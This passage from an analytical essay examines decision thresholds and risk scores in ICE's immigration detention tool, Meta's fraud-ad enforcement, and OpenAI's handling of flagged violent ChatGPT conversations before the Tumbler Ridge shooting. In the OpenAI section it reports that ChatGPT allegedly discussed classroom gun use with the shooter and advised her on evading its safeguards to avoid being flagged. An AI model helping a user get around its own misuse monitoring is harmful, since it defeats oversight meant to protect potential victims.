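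Someone who had crossed the border a few days earlier, in late December 2013, got no points for it. Those few days could not make such a large difference to a person's chance of fleeing. The new version also ignored whether someone had previously fled after a deportation order, which seems much more relevant. It gave no credit for having a lawyer or a pending application for legal status.

The same revision removed the bond recommendation. Under the first version, someone with a high danger rating and a low flight rating could expect the tool to recommend bond. The revised version recommended detaining that person without bond. They could still ask an immigration judge to set bond, but the hearing might be weeks away, and many detained people have no lawyer to help them request one.

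One change did make the danger score more plausible, according to Evans and Koulish. Ordinary traffic offences no longer added points, so driving without a licence could not make someone a medium danger. That offence is common among the people ICE arrests because some states refuse licences to people who cannot prove their immigration status.

### After 5 June 2017

The tool last recommended release in New York on 5 June 2017. ICE said it removed the option to align with an executive order. An executive order can change whom the government wants to detain, but it doesn't make a person with strong family ties and no criminal record any more likely to flee.

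*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would be misleading, because the Trump administration also changed whom ICE arrested. But the people ICE arrests and the attitudes of its staff rarely change overnight. An abrupt fall in releases just when the tool stopped recommending release was therefore probably caused by the change to the tool, unless ICE gave its staff another instruction at the same time.

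Hausman found that removing the release recommendation cut releases from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Staff could have prevented this drop by overriding the tool more often. They still had the authority to release people, and the change gave them no new information about any detainee. But officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

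In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation may have protected judges from public blame. ICE officers and supervisors also had to consider their employer. When ICE removed release from the tool's list of recommendations, officers and supervisors learned what headquarters wanted, even though it had not formally forbidden release. An officer could still propose release, but needed approval from a supervisor who also worked for ICE.

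The supervisors' behaviour is consistent with pressure from above, but Hausman's results don't show their motives. Some may have agreed with the new policy, and others may have found it easier to accept a recommendation than to write a reason for rejecting it. About half of the releases continued, so staff did not treat the change as an absolute ban.

### What the New York records show

In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records of the change. After months with almost no response, the NYCLU sued in December. ICE produced spreadsheets of its New York decisions, and the NYCLU used them in a second federal lawsuit, filed in 2020.

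*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), written for that case, analysed 20,433 decisions made between January 2013 and September 2019. Hausman had previously worked on immigration cases as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, but the figures are ICE's own. The last three columns of the table cover only people rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | Everyone: detained without bond | Low-risk: recommended for release | Low-risk: released | Low-risk: detained without bond |
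|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 56 | 62 | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 234 | 179 | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 79 | 29 | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 148 | 33 | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019, to September | 98% | 0 | 2 | 96% |

Hausman told the court that ICE's New York office released about 16% of people before 6 June 2017 and under 2% afterwards. That comparison overstates the effect of the 2017 change, because the earlier average includes 2013 and 2014, when releases were much more common. Most of the rise in detention came in 2015, after ICE had removed the bond recommendation. The office set bond for 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The tool may have caused much of this fall, but ICE's enforcement priorities changed at the same time, and the office handled half as many cases in 2015 as in 2014.

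The figures for 2017 show that New York staff were already ignoring the tool before ICE changed it. Between January and 5 June, the tool recommended releasing 148 low-risk people. Over the whole year, the office released 33 low-risk people and set a bond for 3, so at least 112 of the 148, or about three quarters, must have stayed in detention without bond. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, a separate report on New York, Koulish and Evans (2020) date the start of this dissent to February 2017, the month after President Trump took office. They argue that the dissent led to the June change, but the new president could have caused both.

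In the New York records for 2018, the tool made no recommendation for 144 of the 163 low-risk people and recommended detention for the other 19. These figures don't quite support the NYCLU's statement that the program now automatically recommends detention for all immigrants. Supervisors could have released the 144 without overriding the tool, yet they detained at least 139 of them. Before June 2017, supervisors would have had to write down a reason for detaining most of these people, but after that they didn't have to.

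These records end in September 2019, so they can't show how ICE has used the tool since then.

### Whether the tool was ever accurate

Nobody outside the government has seen evidence that the tool's ratings were accurate, even in the first version, so we can't conclude that ICE detained people whom the tool had correctly identified as safe. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, and the department produced none. A guide for staff said only that the method followed "current industry standard risk assessment techniques". The department may have tested the tool and failed to keep or release the results, but without those results a low rating is weak evidence of low risk.

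The tool's treatment of drink driving suggests that some scores were wrong from the start. A drink-driving charge added 7 points when the tool assessed whether to detain or release someone. But when it assessed how secure a detention centre the person needed, it scored the charge by its ordinary severity, which was worth 2 points in the first version. If drink driving really made someone as dangerous as a murderer, the charge should have counted at least as much when ICE decided which detainees to house together.

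Evans and Koulish argue that such scores followed enforcement policy rather than risk. According to an early guide for staff, ICE had developed the tool "to better support ICE immigration enforcement priorities". Their argument is strongest for the 2015 flight-risk ratings, which depended mainly on dates taken from a presidential policy. It is weaker for the original version, which used family ties, a stable address and past attempts to flee. These are reasonable factors, though nobody has shown that the tool weighted them correctly.

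They go further and argue that the tool led to unconstitutional detention on a huge scale. That is their legal conclusion, and they also want to end immigration detention altogether. Readers who disagree on both points can still accept their findings about the scoring, because those come from the government's own documents.

Testing the ratings would require data on what people did after ICE released them. By 2018, ICE released so few people that recent cases would provide little evidence. An analyst could instead apply each version of the scoring to the same group of people released earlier and see which version best predicted missed hearings and new arrests.

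Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. ICE did not normally give the ratings to detained people, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. Evans and Koulish discovered that the tool treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not included it among those grounds. A lawyer who saw the result could have challenged it. The mistake became known only after a legal fight that began with requests for documents in 2014. The department first replied that it had no records describing how the tool worked.

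### Changing the inputs and changing the model

The European loan officers got the ratings they wanted by entering false debts and living costs, one application at a time. ICE did not need to falsify anyone's record, because an operator can change how many points a true fact is worth. It can also choose a cut-off that suits it, as Meta did with its fraud predictions. Either change affects every later case, and an audit that compares the entries with the original documents will not detect it.

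The damage is easier to reverse, however, because ICE's changes left the facts in each file intact. When a loan officer replaces true debts with false ones, the bank has to find the true figures again before it can produce an accurate rating. If ICE kept the old scoring rules, it could apply them to the same people and show exactly whose rating had changed. Outsiders need both the rules and the files to do this, which is why the lawsuits over records mattered so much.

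ICE's changes also differed in how much information they destroyed. In 2015 it altered the flight ratings, so a supervisor couldn't tell from a "high flight risk" rating whether the person had a history of fleeing or had simply arrived after a certain date. In 2017 it removed a recommendation but kept the low, medium and high ratings. ICE was then ignoring the tool's output instead of gaming it, and Hausman could use the ratings to count how many low-risk people it detained.

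A government that wants to detain recent arrivals regardless of their risk could say so in a separate rule and leave the risk score unchanged. Supervisors would then know whether they were following the rule or the score, and a court could decide whether the rule was lawful without first working out how the score had changed.

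## Meta's fraud predictions and the revenue limit on acting on them

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a model that estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. ICE changed its tool until the recommendations suited it, but Meta could leave its model unchanged because it also decided what the estimates would trigger. Meta is both the operator and the user, and the advertiser is the scored person. The people who lose money to fraudulent ads have no part in deciding how Meta acts on the estimates.

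Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from internal documents that Reuters began to report on in November 2025. The documents cover about four years and come from several departments, including finance, engineering, safety and lobbying. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles, all written by Horwitz, one of them with Tham.

### From a prediction to a price

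Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete for space in auctions. Before the bidding, automated systems calculate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Below that level, a likely scammer can keep bidding but has to pay more to win. Meta developed these "penalty bids" in 2024 and describes them in its documents as a centrepiece of its efforts to reduce scams.

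Meta was also slow to act on advertisers it had already flagged. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads, so they pick up more strikes even if they break the rules no more often per ad. Without knowing how many ads these accounts ran, we can't tell how much of the difference was favouritism.

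Ads bought through Meta's largest Chinese agencies had another protection. When automated systems flagged one, it stayed online until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote in one document that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

### What a 95% cut-off implies

Under the threshold rule from the bail example, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is at least C1 / (C1 + C2), where C1 is the cost of banning an honest advertiser and C2 is the cost of leaving a fraudster in place. A cut-off of 0.95 means C1 is 19 times C2, since 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95.

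Suppose the model correctly gives each of a hundred advertisers a 94% chance of being a fraudster. Banning them all would remove 94 fraudsters and 6 honest firms. If a wrongful ban counts as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place, banning them all means a loss of 114 and banning none a loss of 94, so all hundred stay. If Meta considered the two errors equally bad, it would ban any advertiser with a fraud probability above 50%.

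The figure of 19 comes from comparing a ban with doing nothing, but Meta's alternative to a ban was charging the advertiser more. Suppose the higher price prevents half of a fraudster's harm and costs an honest advertiser a fifth as much as a ban. Switching to a ban would then prevent the other half of the harm and add the other four fifths of the cost. The implied ratio becomes 19 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 12, which still puts a lot of weight on avoiding wrongful bans.

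### Whose costs the cut-off reflects

When Meta wrongly bans an honest firm, the firm loses customers and Meta loses the firm's advertising money. If a fraudster stays, the people it cheats bear most of the loss, while Meta keeps the revenue. Meta therefore sees the two errors very differently than the public does.

Meta also loses revenue when it correctly bans a fraudster, just as the loan clerk loses a commission by correctly refusing a loan. Suppose an advertiser brings in $1,000 a month, and a fraudster costs Meta L a month in fines and lost users. If p is the chance of fraud, a ban pays only when p × L is at least $1,000. A company that considered only its own money would set the cut-off at 95% if L were about $1,053.

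Fines alone seem to have been far too small for that. One document lists expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Another, from November 2024, says that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. If the $1 billion covered a single year, every $1,000 of this revenue would carry about $143 in expected fines, which would never have been enough to justify banning anyone.

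Meta does ban advertisers, so it must consider more than the revenue they bring in. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that users and legitimate advertisers don't want scams on Meta's platforms. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. Meta had less reason to act against scams that harmed only their victims.

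Some reasons for a high cut-off have nothing to do with Meta's profits. A wrongful ban could ruin a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook. Banning a fraudster may also achieve little, because the fraudster can open a new account with an email address and an invented birthday. Meta could instead suspend a suspicious advertiser until it passes an identity check, so an honest firm would lose a few days of advertising. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Some fraudsters would still get through with forged documents.

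### How the higher price deters and earns

A simple auction with invented rules and figures shows why penalty bids can both deter fraudsters and make money. Suppose a fraudster bids $10 for each of three ad slots and faces one honest rival for each. The winner pays just enough to beat the other bid. As a penalty, Meta counts only half of the fraudster's bid.

| Rival's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
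|---|---|---|
| $4 | Fraudster wins, pays $4 | Fraudster wins, pays $8 |
| $6 | Fraudster wins, pays $6 | Rival wins, pays $5 |
| $8 | Fraudster wins, pays $8 | Rival wins, pays $5 |
| Meta's revenue | $18 | $18 |

The fraudster now shows one ad instead of three. If each slot is worth $10 to the fraudster, its profit falls from $12 to $2. Meta earns the same because the price of the remaining scam ad has doubled. If there were a fourth slot and a rival bidding $9, Meta's revenue would fall from $27 to $23.

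Stone said that tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids found fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, the penalty did some good and didn't just charge scammers more. But the extra money goes to Meta rather than the victims, and honest advertisers who look suspicious also pay it. The fraudsters who make the most from each victim can most easily afford the higher price.

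Meta's treatment of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, shows how lenient the policy could be. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it responded by charging Tengze more. Meta says it later cut ties with Tengze but has not said when.

### A limit of $135 million

According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that might cost, in total, more than 0.15% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. Reuters calculates that this was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added that the limit included revenue lost from harmless ads blocked by mistake.

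The revenue limit applies to all advertisers together, unlike a cut-off, which applies to each one separately. Once the team reaches the limit, it can't ban another large advertiser, even one with a 99% predicted probability of fraud. Better predictions help only by reducing how much of the limit the team uses up on honest advertisers. If 20% of the $135 million came from honest advertisers, the team could remove $108 million in fraudulent advertising. A perfect model would raise that to only $135 million.

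The $135 million limit is about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the riskier scam ads. This comparison may exaggerate how strict the limit was, because it presumably applied to new measures and not to routine blocking. Blocking an ad also frees its slot for another advertiser. If a scam ad would have paid $5 and the next bidder pays $4, Meta loses only $1. At that rate, the team could block $675 million of ads before the net loss reached $135 million. It's unclear whether Meta counted the loss this way.

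Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. They aimed for 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Based on revenue of $90 billion in the first half of 2025, the first of these cuts would remove about $2.5 billion of such advertising in six months. The vetting team could hardly have achieved that under a hard limit of $135 million, unless other ads replaced nearly all the lost revenue.

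The same plan concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon. The November 2024 document says that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### Stronger enforcement in China, then less

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done much more. Their ads to people abroad brought the company over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team with stronger enforcement tools cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

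Then, according to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck." Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary. He also said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and that his instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

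In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million in prohibited ads in the previous month. Most of the spending came from accounts with agency protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

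This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the 95% cut-off. An operator might set a high cut-off to avoid banning honest firms, but here staff had already identified the banned ads and gave money as their reason for sparing the agencies.

### The internal estimates and Meta's reply

The best-known figures from the documents measure different things.

| Internal figure | What it covers | Kind of estimate |
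|---|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | Ads for scams and for banned goods and services | Projection from late 2024 |
| 15 billion ads a day | "Higher risk" scam ads shown to users | Estimate from December 2024 |
| $7 billion a year | Revenue from the "higher risk" scam ads | Annual rate in late 2024 |
| Up to $1 billion | Fines over scam ads | Meta's expectation |

The $16 billion includes revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. The $7 billion is closer to an estimate of scam revenue alone, and is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. It covers ads with clear signs of fraud, which Meta had not necessarily confirmed as fraudulent. The 15 billion a day appears to count views, not separate ads. With a little over 3 billion users, that is about five views a day per person.

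Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it had included many legitimate ads and that Meta later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give a new figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to justify planned spending on preventing fraud and other abuse, and that it then spent the money. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Stone said the documents gave a selective view that distorted Meta's approach. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said the leak focused on its attempts to measure the problem and left out the full range of its actions against it.

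An early estimate may well have been too broad, though nobody outside Meta can check by how much. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because fewer people bothered to report them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but people who get no response have little reason to report anything again. Platformer raises a similar doubt about the number of ads removed. That number also rises when scammers submit more ads, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many Meta missed.

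### Whether the predictions were right

The reporting does not show how well *calibrated* the predictions were, meaning whether about 95 in 100 advertisers with a score of 95% were fraudsters. If only 80 were, Meta was banning many honest firms, and its cut-off implied that banning an honest firm was 4 times as bad as missing a fraudster, instead of 19 times. If 99 were, it implied 99 times. We also don't know how many advertisers scored just below the cut-off, so we can't say how many fraudsters a lower one would have caught.

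Meta's definition of fraud is also uncertain. After police in Singapore sent it 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules. The others included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies the advertisers didn't belong to. According to a presentation, these broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A model trained to predict violations of Meta's rules might correctly give such advertisers low scores, even though they were cheating people.

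### Cleaning up the searches that regulators ran

Meta also tried to look better on the measure that regulators used to judge it. Horwitz describes this in a December 2025 article, reprinted as Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Anyone can search Meta's public database of ads, the Ad Library, by keyword. In 2024, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well it was dealing with scams. It feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity.

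Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff eventually went four days without finding any such ads. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not introduce the requirement, but it is impossible to tell from the documents whether the searches influenced that decision.

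Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, since each deletion was a real improvement, but the deletions improved the search results much more than the platforms. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 500 of them match the regulators' keywords. Deleting 450 of those reduces the scams that regulators find by 90% but the total by only 4.5%. A regulator who relied on the searches would greatly overestimate Meta's progress. This is an example of adversarial Goodhart, with Meta in the same position as the loan officer.

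Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries and made the tactic part of a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules. A regulator could make its test harder to game by keeping its keywords secret or checking a random sample of the ads people see. Taiwan now scans ads on Meta's platforms with its own AI system.

### What changed Meta's calculation in Taiwan

Meta had estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year on 2024 figures. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

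In 2024, Taiwan demanded verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied after calculating that the fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Before the rule, ads that broke Meta's policies had brought in about $342 million a year there, and fines for about 1,900 ads would equal that amount.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over the following year, but it had also introduced other measures. Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm there. A fine in one country can change a global company's behavior there without making fraud much less profitable overall.

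### Lawsuits and investigations

Meta was under pressure before the leak. In June 2025, 42 attorneys general asked it to act on fraudulent investment ads, according to *42 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Meta to Take Action* (2025), a notice from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The internal documents also mention a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation into ads for financial scams. After the first Reuters article, two senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

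The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and misleading them about safety (Hindustan Times' *Meta trouble?*). The territory wants Meta to give up its improper profits (V.I. Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026, followed by Santa Clara County, California, in May and Rhode Island, the first US state to bring such a suit, in October (Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*).

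The Consumer Federation and Santa Clara County say Meta's revenue limits automatically hold back enforcement that would cost too much, according to CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*. Meta says the county's claim relies on a report that distorts the company's motives. It also calls Rhode Island's suit "unfounded", according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. These lawsuits draw heavily on the Reuters articles, so they add little independent evidence unless the courts obtain more of Meta's records.

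Section 230, a US law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. In March 2026, one federal judge reached opposite conclusions about it in two cases over ads that had lured people into buying worthless shares. Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* explains that the plaintiffs in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the ads' text and images, and the judge let their case continue. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were financial professionals whom the ads falsely showed recommending shares. They complained mainly that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and the judge dismissed their claims.

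The allegation in *Bouck* is plausible. When Horwitz placed test ads promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's software suggested alternative wording that included "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Meta also argued in *Bouck* that its ad review was automated, so nobody had looked at the ad at issue. The judge found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to rely on automated review (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). But in June he dismissed *Bouck* as well, ruling that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In August Meta relied on Section 230 again in *Suddeth* (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

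The government lawsuits may avoid some of these obstacles because they also concern Meta's promises to the public. In The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026), Santa Clara's lawyer said that Meta's internal documents contradict its claims to be protecting users.

Meta has expanded verification. Stone said in December 2025 that 70% of its revenue came from advertisers it considered verified; the documents put the share at 55% in 2024. Meta has also added warnings about suspicious friend requests and about requests to link a new device to a WhatsApp account. None of these changes affects the 95% cut-off. Thailand planned to make platforms verify advertisers' identities from 1 November 2026, and Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*.

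On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. Its investigation, begun in 2024, found millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU had seen billions of times (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The risk had stayed much the same across four of Meta's annual risk reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*.

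Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. It said it had taken down 92% of the ads before any user reported them, according to Fakti's *EC*. The article also cites a European consumer organisation's finding that Meta rejected nearly 43% of reports of illegal ads.

Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at more than $200 billion. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be over $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in fines Meta had expected and the $7 billion a year it was earning from higher-risk scam ads.

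## OpenAI's misuse flags and the decision not to call the police

Meta kept earning money from advertisers it suspected of fraud. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had almost nothing to gain from keeping one suspicious customer, and it closed her account. The dispute is over why it didn't also call the police.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, and some urged senior managers to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account.

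On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). She killed eight people, and reports of nine deaths include her own.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after learning of the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

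### What the flag was right about

In a statement quoted in The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), OpenAI said the system looks for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities". By that standard the flag seems to have been correct, since OpenAI decided the account had broken its rules and the people suing the company don't dispute that. But we can't infer from one correct flag how often the system flags harmless conversations.

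A misuse flag is based on what somebody has typed, so it is only a proxy for whether that person will attack anyone. People also write about shootings because they are angry, morbidly curious or working on a novel.

### One flag in a thousand

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them will later carry out an attack. An automated system flags 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. Even this low error rate produces about 100,000 false flags, so only about one in a thousand flagged users is a future attacker.

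A flag still raises a person's estimated risk greatly, from one in ten million to about one in a thousand. But if the company reported every flag, police would investigate about 1,010 harmless people for each attacker. By the threshold rule from the bail example, reporting every flag is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is at least 1,010 times as bad as a needless report. Many people would accept that ratio for an attack that kills eight. But that ratio is high enough only if reporting an attacker always prevents the attack. If police can prevent only one attack in ten, the ratio has to be about 10,100.

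OpenAI's managers had more than an automated flag to go on, because staff had read the conversations. Suppose reviewers in the example judge 89 of the 99 flagged attackers to be a credible risk, along with 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless people. The company could report all 1,089, or only those who have also mentioned a target, a means and a time. Few people mention all three, whether they are dangerous or not.

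| Group | Future attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the automated system | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Judged a credible risk by reviewers | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Also mentioned a target, a means and a time | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Reporting everyone the human reviewers pick out is worthwhile if missing an attacker is at least about 11 times as bad as making a needless report, or 112 times as bad if police can prevent only one attack in ten. Under the strictest rule, nearly half of the reports are correct, but the company does not report 80 of the attackers the reviewers picked out.

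These figures are invented, and the real ones could be very different. To estimate the risk that Van Rootselaar's account indicated in June 2025, we would need to know how many other accounts worried the reviewers as much, and how many of those accounts' users later attacked someone. We can't estimate that risk from the shooting alone, just as we can't refute an estimate of default risk with one repaid loan.

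### What the police already knew

A report would also have let the police combine OpenAI's information with facts that only they had. RCMP officers had gone to the family's home over mental-health concerns, most recently in spring 2025. They had also once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. If such a history were five times as common among attackers as among the harmless people the reviewers picked out, the 8% risk would rise to about 31%.

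On the other hand, the police already knew about the guns and the mental-health crises, and that knowledge had not prevented the attack. Nobody knows whether the police would have acted differently had they seen the chats.

Van Rootselaar may not have had a definite plan in June 2025. US prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring with her, and they allege that the two discussed preparations from November 2025 onwards. They also allege that in January 2026 she suggested attacking her old school instead of a shopping mall.

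OpenAI also says in its defence that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use of ChatGPT fell in November from about 30 messages a day to about three, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). But someone can be dangerous before choosing a place to attack. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT talked with her about using a gun in a classroom and advised her on getting round its safeguards to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If she followed that advice, she was gaming the system, and a lack of later flags would be weak evidence that she had become less dangerous.

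### Credible and imminent

OpenAI's rule in June 2025 was to go to the police only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It said it set the bar this high mainly to protect the privacy of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users and to avoid the harm caused by reporting people too readily. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced could cause a young person "distress", as Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* notes. Edelson PC, a law firm that represents some of the victims' families, asks whether OpenAI's rules also took account of the harm of failing to report.

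The concern about over-reporting is reasonable. In the example, even after human review, about 11 of every 12 people reported are harmless. Some of them would be teenagers in distress, and a visit from armed officers could go badly. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to it, and then it can't encourage them to get help.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend here. A credible risk is likely enough to take seriously, while an imminent one is likely to happen soon. It makes sense to wait for a risk to become imminent if you can keep watching for further signs. But after OpenAI banned the account, no more messages came from it. Any further signs would have to come from a new account, and OpenAI didn't learn she had one until after the attack.

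The plaintiffs' accounts differ on whether OpenAI's safety staff judged the threat imminent. In lawsuits filed in April 2026, families say that staff had concluded the threat was credible and imminent, according to The Star. British Columbia alleges in its own complaint, as described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that reviewers found a credible risk and OpenAI's leadership replied that the case did not meet a "higher threshold".

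What the managers did wrong, if anything, depends on how serious the staff thought the threat was. If the staff thought an attack was imminent, the managers rejected their assessment of the facts. If the staff thought only that the risk was credible, both sides may have agreed about the danger. The managers would then have applied the company's rule as written, and the fault would lie mostly with the rule.

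### What is known about the motive

Seven families suing OpenAI allege that it stayed silent to protect its reputation and its planned initial public offering, according to an article from The Verge republished by AIChief. They also claim that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Later lawsuits, covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), blame executives who handled the company's public and political relations.

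Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the allegations about how the company reached its decision were false. He said that Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, had no part in the original decision, and that concern for the company's image had not outweighed safety, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*.

The evidence of a conflict of interest is much weaker at OpenAI than at Meta, where an employee wrote that punishing advertising agencies would cost too much revenue. The reporting supports the claim that OpenAI's staff disagreed and that management decided not to call the police. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but didn't require it to give the police personal data, so the choice was its own. The claim that managers made this choice to protect the company's image or its share sale is an inference. The facts fit OpenAI's account equally well, because a manager unconcerned with the company's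 image could have made the same decision based on the word "imminent".

The inference is plausible, because OpenAI had a private reason to prefer silence. Someone who receives a needless police visit may go to the press, and a reputation for reporting customers could drive others away. Failing to report an attacker embarrasses the company only if someone later connects the attack with the chats. Judges have an incentive to be cautious, because the mistake people notice is releasing the wrong person. OpenAI probably had the opposite incentive, at least until the shooting.

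Records of how OpenAI handled other cases would be better evidence of its motives than arguments about incentives. If OpenAI had reported people whose chats were no more alarming than Van Rootselaar's, it would have to explain why it treated her differently. If it had consistently declined to report such people, a strict reporting rule would explain the decision without any special concern about publicity, although a company could also adopt such a rule out of self-interest.

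### The new referral rules

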